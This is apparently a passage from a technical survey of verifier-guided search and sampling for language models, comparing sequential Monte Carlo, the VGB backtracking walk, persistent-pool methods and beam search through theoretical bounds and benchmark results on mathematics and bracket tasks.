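If the Bellman error is small enough, compounding does little damage. With ε = 1/H, a score can differ from the exact value by at most a factor of (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below 2.72. Zhu and Lu prove that SMC then needs only polynomial compute. Let L be the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step. For a distance of δ, it is sufficient to have

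N ≥ L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ).

The table shows the result for H = 20, L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

| Bellman error ε | Sufficient number of candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 335 million |

The factor L⁶ may be a bigger obstacle than ε, because a good verifier should lower its score sharply after a serious mistake. If the score correctly falls from 0.5 to 0.01, L is at least 50 and L⁶ is at least about 16 billion. The condition also excludes scores of zero, which the a-b-c task requires. C_act is less restrictive because it limits only how fast the value can rise.

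Zhu and Lu also analyze a method that corrects a single path without a population. At each step, it samples several continuations, chooses one in proportion to its score and records the group's average score. It uses these averages to compute an exact correction for the finished output, then applies that correction in a Metropolis–Hastings test to determine whether the new output replaces the previous one. When the Bellman error is on the order of 1/H, the compute grows roughly as L · H³ and only logarithmically as the required distance shrinks. Plain SMC scales better with H, as H², but its compute is inversely proportional to the distance.

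Rohatgi and colleagues show that the errors of a single path don't accumulate over the steps if the verifier's scores are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for a slightly different reward. The path is then an exact sample from the target for that other reward, so its error depends only on how different the two rewards are. Training a verifier by regression on finished outputs doesn't guarantee this consistency. Some other verifiers are consistent by construction, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why they have seemed more effective for choosing individual steps.

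### Testing the conditions with two prompts

To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a language task with known values. They used Qwen3-0.6B with two prompts. The base distribution is the model's distribution of outputs for the first prompt, and the target is its distribution for the second. The reward is a text's probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The value of a prefix is the same ratio for that prefix, so computing it takes only two evaluations of the model.

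In the first experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom, so the exact value of every prefix was 1. The team built 50 flawed verifiers that each favored a different style, such as that of a news article. The preference was strongest at the start and faded to nothing by the last of 64 tokens. For each verifier, they ran SMC 200 times with 32 candidates per run.

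They measured SMC's error by comparing the average log-probability of each token in its texts with that in texts from the target. Their estimates of the chi-squared divergence were too noisy, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. The error was larger for verifiers with a larger divergence halfway through the text, with a correlation of 0.81. Three more sets of prompts gave similar results, as did verifiers with weaker preferences.

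The base model already matched the target in this experiment, so a search that ignored the verifier would have made no error. The results measure the damage a misleading verifier does and don't show how much a mostly correct one helps.

A second experiment gave SMC exact values and varied the style specified in the target prompt. C_act was extremely large and practically impossible to compute, so the experiment used the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between target and base model instead. SMC's error again rose with this divergence over texts of 32 tokens.

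In a third experiment with flawed verifiers, the team varied the number of candidates from 2 to 128. SMC's error fell as the number rose and was consistently lower than the error from best-of-N or from sampling guided directly by the scores.

These results support the view that coverage and divergence are the quantities that matter, but they do not support the numerical bound. Golowich and colleagues report that the chi-squared divergences were much larger than the number of candidates, so the bound was far above 1 in every case. The log-probability measure is also incomplete, because two very different sets of texts can have the same average log-probabilities. On mathematics problems, a larger divergence often accompanied higher accuracy.

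### What limit theorems leave open at small budgets

As the number of candidates N grows without limit, the output of SMC converges to the target, and the remaining error usually shrinks as 1/√N. These results are classical, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues cite Chopin (2004) for them. A user can't determine from these theorems alone how large N must be before the error is small.

Suppose that only 1% of first steps can lead to a correct answer, and that the verifier recognizes them perfectly. A search with 32 candidates includes none of these steps in 72% of runs (0.99³²). With 1,000 candidates, this almost never happens. SMC converges in this example, by the theorem, but a user with 32 candidates usually gets no correct answer. The estimate of the average reward is still unbiased, but it is zero in most runs and far too high in the others.

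Budgets in practice are often smaller than 32. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies SMC to models that fill in masked words in parallel, using up to four particles for the larger models and up to 16 for the smaller ones. Performance improved significantly with only two particles, which a theorem about large N doesn't explain.

Using a small number of samples can also introduce a systematic error. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies diffusion models that use a reward to adjust each denoising step. It proves that, for normal distributions, estimating this adjustment from a finite number of samples causes reward hacking, even within a single group of similar outputs.

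Suppose, for example, that the clean output is a single number x with mean m and variance v, and the reward is −x²/2 with inverse temperature λ. The exact adjustment averages over all possible clean outputs and pulls m toward zero with strength λ/(1 + λv). An estimate from one sample pulls with strength λ on average. If λ = 10 and v = 0.5, the pull is six times too strong, and repeating the estimate at later steps doesn't reverse it. The paper proposes a formula for lowering λ during generation to counteract the excess.

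### The cost of ignoring later scores

SMC chooses its survivors at each step without knowing how the verifier will score their continuations. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that all of them need more candidates as the horizon grows. In their construction, C_act is 2 and every score is within a factor of about 20 of the exact value. No myopic method with at most

log H / (4 · log log H)

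candidates can then come within 1/3 of the target for all problems of this kind, once H is large enough. This holds even if the method can inspect the score of every possible prefix up to the current step.

The construction builds on the delayed verifier. With one candidate, the method must choose each digit before the scores show which digit was better, so it is wrong half the time. With two candidates, it could keep one with each digit and wait for the scores. But during the wait, each candidate faces its own series of delayed choices, and with only one candidate on each branch, the method has to guess at those. If both candidates instead start with the same digit, the method can cover both options in the later choices, but it has guessed the first digit. Golowich and colleagues repeat this nesting for larger populations, so the method must always either guess now or enter the next series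 of choices with fewer candidates on each branch.

The required number of candidates grows so slowly with the horizon H that it has little practical effect. The construction needs N^(4N) steps to defeat N candidates, which is 531,441 steps for three candidates and over four billion for four. The proof also applies only when N is large. This lower bound is far below the best guarantees for SMC, which need a number of candidates at least proportional to H. Still, the result shows that myopic methods cannot avoid some dependence on the horizon, even when every score is within a constant factor of the truth.

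A method that looks ahead or backtracks could avoid this limit, but it still needs more scores when the verifier is imperfect. In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) count the scores that any method must request. With exact scores, one path needs a number proportional to H. If the scores can be wrong by a constant factor, every method that comes within 0.1 of the target for all such problems needs at least on the order of H²/log²H scores. This answers a question that Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010. SMC with restarts uses about H candidates for H steps, or about H² scores, and the best backtracking methods need about as many, so both are close to optimal. SMC has the advantage that it can request the scores for all candidates in parallel.

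The lower bound assumes that almost nothing is known about the target in advance. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove that fewer scores are enough if the target belongs to a known set of distributions and the logarithm of the set's size grows more slowly than H². They propose this as a model of test-time training, in which the system updates the base model's weights during the search. Feedback on one prefix can then improve the choices at others, whereas SMC and backtracking with fixed weights need new scores for each prefix.

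## Returning to discarded candidates and looking ahead

Acting on an early score is less risky if the search can undo the choice later. The search can also generate a little further before choosing, so that the next score informs the choice. Beam search and ordinary SMC neither undo choices nor look ahead in this way.

### A random walk that can delete steps

VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, holds a single prefix and moves it up and down the tree of possible outputs. Each move either deletes the last step or adds a new one. The walk chooses among its options in proportion to these weights:

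- deleting the last step: V̂(current prefix)
- adding a particular step: π_ref(step | current prefix) · V̂(new prefix)

At the empty prefix, the walk can only add a step, and at a complete output, it can only delete one. The walk uses the same weights for adding steps as sampling along a single guided path, so the two methods differ only in the walk's option to delete.

In the a-b-c task with three letters, the prefix "a" has value 4/9, which is the weight for deleting. Adding a or b has weight 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 each, and adding c has weight 0. The walk therefore deletes with probability 1/2 and adds a or b with probability 1/4 each. With exact values, a prefix's value equals the average value of its continuations, so every incomplete prefix after the first step is equally likely to grow or shrink. The walk then takes H² moves on average to reach H steps for the first time. A single guided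 path needs only H steps, so if the verifier is perfect, allowing deletions just wastes moves.

The option to delete a digit becomes useful when the verifier's scores lag behind. In the earlier task, where each 1 multiplies the reward by e and the verifier lags by one digit, VGB adds 0 and 1 equally often, as a guided path does. After it adds a digit, however, the scores of the possible next prefixes reflect whether that digit was a good choice. So in the middle of a string, the walk deletes a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41.

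### Why wrong intermediate scores don't change the target

Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the same number doesn't change the walk. If that number is π_ref(prefix), deleting the last step has weight π_ref(prefix) · V̂(prefix), and adding a step has weight π_ref(new prefix) · V̂(new prefix). Adding a step then has the same weight as deleting that step from the new prefix.

In the long run, a walk with this symmetry visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of the moves out of it. A complete output y has only one move out, with weight π_ref(y) · r(y) if the search uses the exact reward there. Complete outputs therefore appear in the proportions of the target distribution, whatever positive scores the verifier gives to prefixes. Wrong scores only change how long the walk takes to reach these proportions.

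Rohatgi and colleagues limit this time under two assumptions. The reward of a complete output must be exact, and every other score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the walk needs on the order of

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves. If it ends on a complete output, the distribution of that output is within a total variation distance of δ from the target. The proof extends one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for a random walk that turns approximate counting into approximate sampling.

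Most runs, however, end on an incomplete output. With exact values, the walk spends an equal share of its moves between each pair of neighboring lengths, so it is at a complete output 1/(2H) of the time, or 1 time in 40 when outputs have 20 steps. With errors in the values, the theorem guarantees that a run ends on a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). The search must therefore restart on the order of H times, which raises the total to about H³ moves. A modified walk that stays longer at complete outputs reduces the total to about H².

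The theorem requires every score to be reasonably accurate, which can't be guaranteed with a learned verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result that only requires accuracy on average. The averages of V̂/V* and V*/V̂ over prefixes from the target must both be at most 1 + ε, and the final reward no longer has to be exact. The walk then takes on the order of H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ moves, which is over 30 billion for 20 steps and δ = 0.1. All but a fraction δ of the target's outputs get at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of their proper probability, or about 1/14,000 with ε = 0.2. Under the same kind of average error, Golowich and colleagues' bound for SMC is much better, with about H³ scores and a small total distance, but it requires exact final rewards.

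A small mean-squared error in the logarithm of the scores is an even weaker condition, and it isn't enough for any method that lacks exact final rewards. In the counterexample, half of the target's outputs start with 0, but the base model's outputs almost never do. After the 0, nearly all the target's probability is on one hidden sequence of digits. The verifier scores every prefix that starts with 0 as if it followed this sequence. Its average error is small because the base model rarely starts with 0 and the target rarely leaves the sequence, but its scores contain no information about the sequence.

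### Stopping at the first complete output

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete output it reaches. This avoids the reruns but loses the guarantee, because the intermediate scores affect which output the walk reaches first.

The loss can be small. In the a-b-c task with the letter a overrated by 20%, the first complete output's distance from the target works out to about 0.03 at both 100 and 400 letters. For a guided path, the distance is 0.35 at 100 letters and 0.64 at 400. The walk crosses the early positions many times before it finishes, so it has many chances to undo an early error, and only the last few letters keep a noticeable bias.

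One experiment used strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". The base model was a small Transformer trained on strings in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. When Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, it completed the string correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a verifier on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 more from each method, without using exact rewards.

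| Method | Average steps | Correct, % | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Single guided path | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Best of 8 tokens at each position | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9 | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

Always taking the highest-scoring token produces correct completions most often but finds few different ones. VGB is nearly as accurate as this method and finds as many different completions as the guided path. It takes 393 steps, somewhat more than the 17² = 289 that exact values would require. Adding momentum makes VGB less likely to reverse direction, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of five.

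With the same 393 steps, a search could generate 23 guided paths. If it could check them exactly, it would almost certainly find a correct one. So in this task VGB is useful mainly when there is no exact check or when the variety of outputs matters.

A second test measured that variety on 12 unusual openings, with exact rewards for complete strings. The error in the positions of the opening brackets averaged 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for the guided path, and VGB did better on all 12. The momentum version was no closer to the target distribution than the guided path. Repeated sampling from the base model until a string is correct gives the target distribution exactly, but it took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. For strings this short, VGB saves about a third of the steps but still has some error. The saving should grow with string length if the chance of sampling a correct string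 falls exponentially.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB came closer than the guided path to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal on the types of items in the lists and the number of different test cases. VGB was also correct more often when the verifier used the base model's internal states averaged over all tokens so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token.

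Backtracking can help even with a very crude verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same model for a sentence without the letter e, and it succeeded 6 times in 10,000. The standard method forbids any token that contains an e and never goes back. In one sentence, it wrote "hamburgars" where it needed "hamburgers". VGB used a verifier that only checks for an e and assumes that each remaining token has the same fixed risk of containing one. A language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the standard method's, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. In a test with 16 tokens, one attempt by the standard method took 148,251 steps.

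### Why keeping old prefixes isn't enough

VGB returns to earlier prefixes one step at a time. Tran and colleagues instead store every generated prefix and its PRM score in what they call a persistent pool, and let the search continue from any of them. If each round generates N new prefixes, the pool contains at most N(t + 1) prefixes after t rounds, far fewer than in the full tree.

The obvious rule, extending the M highest-scoring prefixes in the whole pool, never returns to an older prefix that it has passed over. Suppose M = 2 and the pool contains prefixes with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The search extends the first two, which also stay in the pool. They still rank above the 0.7 prefix in every later round, so the top two must come from these two and their continuations. If the first two are wrong and overrated, the search can keep extending them without ever trying the third.

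Subpool Selection breaks this pattern by ranking only a random sample of the pool. The sampled fraction equals the pool's average PRM score, but the sample always contains at least M prefixes. Suppose the pool holds 40 prefixes with an average score of 0.5, and the search extends eight per round. It samples 20 prefixes and extends the best eight of those. The prefix ranked 15th overall then has about a one-in-three chance of being extended, instead of none.

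The rule explores more when scores are low, on the assumption that low scores mean the verifier has found nothing good. But this means the search returns to weaker prefixes least often when a PRM overrates everything. If the average score is 0.9, the search leaves out only four of the 40 prefixes, so the best eight of the rest always come from the top 12.

The exact share matters little in practice. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Tran and colleagues tried fixed shares from 10% to 90%, and accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 88.0% with no clear trend. The adaptive rule reached 87.8%.

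### Sequential Monte Carlo over the whole history

Their second method, Power Backtrack SMC, resamples from the pool instead of ranking it. Ordinary SMC compares prefixes of the same length. Here the target in round t covers prefixes of every length up to t + 1, in proportion to

π_ref(prefix) · s(prefix)^βₜ,

where s is the PRM score and βₜ is an inverse temperature that rises from round to round. Each round has three steps.

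1. Draw N prefixes from the pool in proportion to their weights and extend each by one step.
2. Draw N·t old prefixes from the pool in the same way and keep them unchanged.
3. Combine the two groups and give every prefix a new weight.

A prefix can now enter the pool in two ways, as a new extension or as an old prefix that the search kept. The weight has to correct for both. A new extension appears in proportion to its parent's score, since the search chose the parent before generating the step. A kept prefix appears in proportion to its own score. If α is the share assigned to new extensions, the correction for most prefixes is

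F = s(prefix)^βₜ / [α · s(parent)^βₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · s(prefix)^βₜ₋₁].

If a prefix could have arrived in only one way, the formula drops the term for the other way. A new prefix gets the weight α·F and a kept one gets (1 − α)·F/t, because there are t times as many kept prefixes as new ones.

If α = 0.6 and both powers are 1, a prefix with a score of 0.8 and a parent score of 0.4 has F = 0.8/(0.24 + 0.32) = 1.43. With the two scores reversed, F = 0.4/(0.48 + 0.16) = 0.63. A step that raises the score therefore increases the prefix's weight, as in ordinary SMC, but here this also applies to older prefixes.

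Tran and colleagues prove that the weighted pool converges to its target in each round as N grows, though the experiments used N = 8. The target depends on PRM scores, not on correct answers, so the theorem doesn't show that the search corrects the PRM's errors.

The power schedule also makes the search increasingly greedy. When the scores are fairly even, each round adds almost 9 to the power β, so β is around 90 after ten rounds. A prefix that scores 0.95 then counts more than 100 times as much in the target as an equally probable one that scores 0.90. Late in the search, Power Backtrack SMC therefore returns to old prefixes mainly when their scores are close to the best.

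### What persistent pools add

Tran and colleagues compared both methods with standard ones on MATH500, AIME 2024, a set of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC competition, and Minerva Math, which includes science problems. All methods used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The standard methods used 32 candidates, and both new methods used 8 new prefixes per round. Each cell shows average accuracy in percent over the four benchmarks, followed by the number of tokens generated per problem.

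| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 52.6 (24,865) | 48.1 (24,883) | 45.2 (22,303) |
| Beam search | 52.1 (35,254) | 48.1 (37,501) | 46.8 (30,578) |
| DVTS | 51.4 (31,981) | 48.9 (37,793) | 46.6 (29,361) |
| SMC | 51.9 (30,382) | 48.0 (36,446) | 46.1 (34,597) |
| Power Backtrack SMC | 53.8 (17,266) | 49.9 (19,111) | 48.7 (15,106) |
| Subpool Selection | 54.7 (16,314) | 50.6 (15,483) | 47.8 (11,586) |

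The better of the two new methods beats the best standard method by about two points on average for each model and uses far fewer tokens. The averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 from MATH500. On MATH500 alone, Subpool Selection leads by about one point, or five problems.

The difference between 8 and 32 candidates exaggerates the saving. A search with a pool can go back and start new branches after its first eight solutions end. With the 7B model, Subpool Selection generated as many tokens as 21 ordinary answers. The standard methods could also get part of the saving by using fewer candidates. SMC with 16 candidates and the same rising powers, but without old prefixes, reached 86.0% on MATH500 with 11,911 tokens, while plain SMC with 32 candidates reached 86.7% with 23,307.

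The ablations therefore give a better estimate of what returning adds. They use the 7B model and the same four benchmarks.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SMC: add old prefixes | 49.1 (13,634) | 52.3 (17,641) |
| SMC with rising powers: add old prefixes | 51.1 (17,358) | 53.8 (17,266) |
| Persistent pool: rank random subpools instead of the whole pool | 51.6 (18,497) | 54.7 (16,314) |

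In the first row, the search with old prefixes also used 29% more tokens, so the gain could come from the old prefixes, the extra tokens, or both. The second row is the fairest comparison, because the token counts are almost equal. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by 1.5 points on MATH500 and by 2.6 to 3.5 points on the others.

Both versions store older prefixes, so the last row tests whether the search benefits from reaching them. The gain was 3.2 points on Minerva Math but only 0.7 points on MATH500, and it amounted to two problems on the AMC set and one on the AIME set. These results support the argument about greedy ranking, but they measure only final accuracy, so they don't show how often the search recovered a correct prefix it had passed over rather than benefiting from more varied choices in general.

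### Looking one step ahead before resampling

A search that looks ahead delays choosing which candidates to keep, rather than reversing the choice later. Giannone and colleagues combine Entropic Annealing, their rule for flattening unequal weights, with Look-ahead Modulation. Before resampling, the base model extends every candidate by one trial step. The PRM scores the result, and the search multiplies the candidate's weight by that score. The search then discards the trial steps, resamples the original prefixes and generates a new next step from each.

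The verifier that lags one digit behind gives the same score to two prefixes that differ only in their last digit. After one trial step, their scores differ by a factor of e, and resampling between them picks the one that ends in 1 with the correct probability, 0.73. A verifier that lags two digits behind would still mislead the search, because its scores after one trial step would not yet depend on the digit that differs.

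Look-ahead Modulation adapts the auxiliary particle filter, an older statistical method that also uses a forecast to choose which candidates to keep. The auxiliary filter divides the forecast out of the weights in the next round, so the forecast guides the search without changing the target. Giannone and colleagues' formula omits this division, so a prefix with good prospects gets credit for them twice, first in the forecast and again when the actual next step arrives.

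They tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions with 2 to 32 particles. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged equally over these particle counts.

| Test and base model | Plain particle filtering | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| 2024, Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| 2025, Qwen3-0.6B | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
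| 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Looking ahead adds 0.6 to 2.2 points to annealing. Each gain is less than one problem out of 30, but all four differences are positive. The smallest gain is hard to interpret because its annealed baseline is one of the two sets of results that appear to be copies of each other.

The table compares methods with the same number of particles, not the same compute. Like annealing, look-ahead runs only in the first half of the steps, so it adds at most 50% more steps. Giannone and colleagues also report a comparison at equal compute on AIME 2024, where look-ahead matched annealing alone while using a quarter to a half as many particles. With half the particles, the extra steps would use less compute than the smaller search saves. This evidence again comes from a single set of 30 problems.

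### Several trial steps with nested SMC

A single trial step is a noisy forecast. Suppose the next step is good 60% of the time after prefix A and 40% of the time after prefix B, and the verifier can recognize good steps. With one trial each, A gets the higher score only 36% of the time, and the two tie nearly half the time. With eight trials each, A has the higher average 72% of the time.

Nested SMC gives each candidate in the main population its own small group of M possible continuations. It weights the candidate for resampling by the group's average score divided by the score of the current prefix, so even the discarded continuations affect the weight. It then keeps one continuation from the group, chosen in proportion to the scores. As M grows, the choice at each step approaches that of a single guided path.

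The method suits discrete diffusion models, which generate text by filling in many masked words at once. The search could score every option for a single word, but two masked words with 50,000 possibilities each can be filled in 2.5 billion ways, so it can score only a sample, such as eight of them.

If the groups are only one step deep, however, nested SMC chooses each step without using later scores. It would fail with the lagging verifier as easily as a guided path does, and Golowich and colleagues' lower bound for methods without look-ahead still applies. To use later scores, nested SMC would have to run each group for several steps before committing the candidate to the first of them.

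### Memory, recomputation and parallel work

The methods differ greatly in how much they generate and how much of it they can generate in parallel. For a 20-line solution and typical settings, the table shows how many lines each method generates and how many sequential rounds it requires. The methods would not all reach the same accuracy.

| Method | Lines generated | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
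| SMC with 32 candidates | 640 | 20 |
| The same with look-ahead in the first half | up to 960 | up to 30 |
| Nested SMC, 32 candidates with 4 continuations each | 2,560 | 20 |
| Persistent pool, 8 new lines in each of 31 rounds | 248 | 31 |
| VGB with 32 sampled continuations per move | about 12,800 | about 400 |

VGB needs so much computation here because it has to compare deleting a line with adding one, and it can estimate the second option only by sampling continuations. The experiments avoided most of this computation by working with single tokens instead of lines. One pass of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, though the verifier still has to score each candidate separately.

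VGB uses the least memory of the methods. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a key-value cache, so it can add a token without reprocessing that text. VGB needs this cache for only one prefix, and it deletes a step by dropping the end of the cache.

A persistent pool would need a cache for hundreds of prefixes, so Tran and colleagues store old prefixes as plain text and keep caches only for the newest N. When the search returns to an old prefix, the model has to process its text again, but it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them. The measured overhead was about 10% of the running time compared with beam search and DVTS. Even so, a pool with eight new prefixes per round finished about 2.5 times as fast as beam search with 32 candidates.

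VGB's 400 rounds are harder to speed up because each move depends on the one before. More processors would let it run walks for many problems at once but would do little to finish any single walk sooner.

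## Sampling from a target distribution or finding one correct answer

VGB takes hundreds of moves because it is designed to produce every good output with the right probability. Someone solving a single mathematics problem doesn't need this, because any correct solution will do.

### Three aims for one search

A search may try to reproduce the target distribution, to have at least one correct candidate in its final set, or to return one correct answer. It can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Suppose a problem has five kinds of correct solution, and the base model writes each kind 2% of the time. The target distribution then gives each kind 20%. Another 5% of the base model's outputs contain an appealing mistake, and the verifier scores them above every correct solution. The remaining outputs are wrong and get low scores.

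Suppose a narrow search always drops everything except the first kind of correct solution, and compare it with best-of-32.

| Search | Distance of the returned output from the target | At least one candidate correct | Returned answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Best-of-32 with the verifier | 0.81 | 97% | 19% |
| Best-of-32 with an exact check | 0.03 | 97% | 97% |

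The narrow search loses four of the five kinds of solution but always answers correctly. Best-of-32 with the verifier is equally far from the target distribution, but it usually returns the appealing mistake, because the mistake appears in at least one of the 32 outputs 81% of the time.

With 0-or-1 rewards, every output in the target distribution is correct. A search whose output distribution is within a distance of 0.1 of the target therefore returns a correct answer at least 90% of the time. Guarantees such as the SMC error bound are sufficient for accuracy, but much stronger than accuracy requires.

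Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee under a weaker condition, that the search produces every correct output with at least 1/F of its target probability. About F·log(1/δ) independent runs, followed by an exact check, then find a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. With F = 10, a single run could be wrong 90% of the time, a distance of 0.9 from the target distribution, but 23 runs would include a correct answer 91% of the time. If the condition fails for a small share of the target distribution, the guarantee weakens by only that share.

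### SMC and best-of-N on each problem

SMC could raise average accuracy while failing on individual problems that best-of-N solves. Golowich and colleagues checked for this by running both methods 100 times on every MATH500 problem, with 32 candidates per run. They used a small Qwen2.5 model as the base model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. Both methods returned the finished solution with the highest PRM score, so they differed only in how they generated the solutions.

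SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems. It also did better on most problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. With 100 runs, the difference in accuracy on one problem has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small differences on single problems may be due to chance. But by chance alone, each method would come out ahead about equally often.

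The test gave SMC and best-of-N the same number of candidates but did not match their compute. SMC scored and resampled the candidates after blocks of at most 64 tokens, so 32 solutions of 2,048 tokens each require at least 1,024 PRM calls, while best-of-N needs 32. Golowich and colleagues describe these calls as the main computational bottleneck. They also found that the PRM often gave unreliable scores to text that stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula, so they cut each block back to its last line break, period or similar mark.

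### Sharper weights can raise accuracy

In a second test, Golowich and colleagues varied λ, the inverse temperature used to turn the PRM's raw output into a probability. A higher λ pushes scores toward 0 or 1. For ten MATH500 problems, they estimated the chi-squared divergence between the exact intermediate target and the one defined by the PRM. They then measured how often a final candidate was correct, choosing it at random so that the PRM's final selection would not affect the result.

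Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger, although their error bound gets worse as the divergence grows. They suspect that sharper weights remove more of the incorrect partial solutions but also miss some kinds of correct ones, which makes the divergence very large.

A small example shows that both can happen at once. Approaches A and B always lead to a correct answer, and the base model starts with each 10% of the time. The other 80% of its prefixes follow approach C, which never works. At λ = 1, the PRM scores A, B and C at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

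| λ | Share of the PRM's distribution on A or B | Share on B alone | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 64% | 12% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 97% | 3.6% | 6.2 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 211 |

The exact target gives A and B half each. At λ = 8, the search has almost no candidates left that use B, so the divergence from the target is very large, but nearly every remaining candidate will be correct. This benefit depends on how the PRM ranks the approaches. If it scored C at 0.7, above both correct approaches, raising λ from 1 to 4 would reduce the share on A and B from 14% to 10%.

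The result is consistent with the error bound, which limits the distance from the target and doesn't predict accuracy when that limit is loose. The bound also assumes an exact reward at the last step, which a PRM can't provide on mathematics problems. The test also doesn't show that less accurate verifiers are better, because it compares settings of one PRM on only ten problems.

Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of accuracy should be based on whether the search covers some part of the target, rather than whether it matches the whole. In mathematics, the phrasing of a solution may not matter much, so a search that always writes the same proof has lost little. They leave open which measure of success should replace total variation distance. A useful measure would have to ignore the loss of B alone in the example but penalize the loss of both A and B.

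### When maximizing reward finds less of it

Despite these results, following the highest scores can make beam search reject the best first step, even when the scores are exact values. A simple example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how much reward a search can lose this way.

The base model writes a string of H random binary digits, where H is even. The reward depends on the first digit and on the second half of the string.

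| String | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starts with 0, second half all zeros | 1 |
| Starts with 1 | 2^(1−H/2) |
| Any other string | 0 |

A 20-digit string that starts with 1 always earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, which happens with probability 1/1,024. A first digit of 1 therefore has twice the value of a first digit of 0.

The digits from the second to the tenth don't affect the reward, so this ordering holds for every prefix of up to ten digits. Beam search keeps prefixes that start with 1 and deletes the others. By the tenth digit, 512 different prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width up to 512. The search then returns an output with a reward of 0.002.

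Sampling from the target distribution does far better. The values of the two possible first digits are in the ratio 1 to 2, so a third of the target's outputs start with 0. These all earn the full reward, because the target excludes outputs that earn nothing. The average reward is about 0.33, and ten samples include a full-reward output 98% of the time. A single path guided by the exact values can draw each sample in 20 steps. It starts with 0 a third of the time, and it writes only zeros in the second half because the values there drop to zero after any wrong digit.

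To avoid this, beam search would need a verifier that scores each prefix by the best reward it can still reach, not the average. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that even a beam of width 1 would then find the best output. But the average is much easier to learn from random completions.

They also note that beam search can get a higher reward than sampling from the target distribution. Suppose one first step has probability 1% and always leads to a reward of 1, while every other first step leads to 0.1. If beam search considers every option, it takes the rare step and gets a reward of 1. Sampling from the target distribution takes that step only 9% of the time, so its average reward is 0.18.

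Rohatgi and colleagues give other reasons for treating guided generation as sampling. Some applications need the distribution itself, and experiments, including those by Puri and colleagues, suggest that sampling is more robust to imperfect verifiers. For problems with one correct answer, the second reason is more relevant than the counterexample, which depends on graded rewards.

### How the final choice changes the value of diversity

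The value of keeping diverse candidates depends on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose one search ends with eight copies of a solution that is correct with probability 0.7. Another ends with eight independent solutions, each correct with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

Choosing from the copies would succeed 70% of the time with any selection method. Choosing from the varied set would succeed 94% of the time with an exact checker, 30% with a random choice, and somewhere in between with a learned verifier. The varied set is better only if the verifier picks a correct solution more than 74% of the time when the set contains one.

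*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how much accuracy the final choice loses in practice, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems. One method tested, Monte Carlo tree search, completes prefixes, scores the finished answers and uses the average scores to decide where to search next.

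| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, exact choice | 79.8 |
| Best-of-8, choice by PRM score | 72.7 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| One path, best of 6 continuations per step | 71.6 |
| One path, best of 20 continuations per step | 71.2 |

An exact checker would add 7.1 points to best-of-8 without further generation. None of the tree searches did better than best-of-8 with the PRM, although they generated considerably more tokens. For a single path, choosing the continuation with the highest PRM score from 20 options instead of 6 made no real difference.

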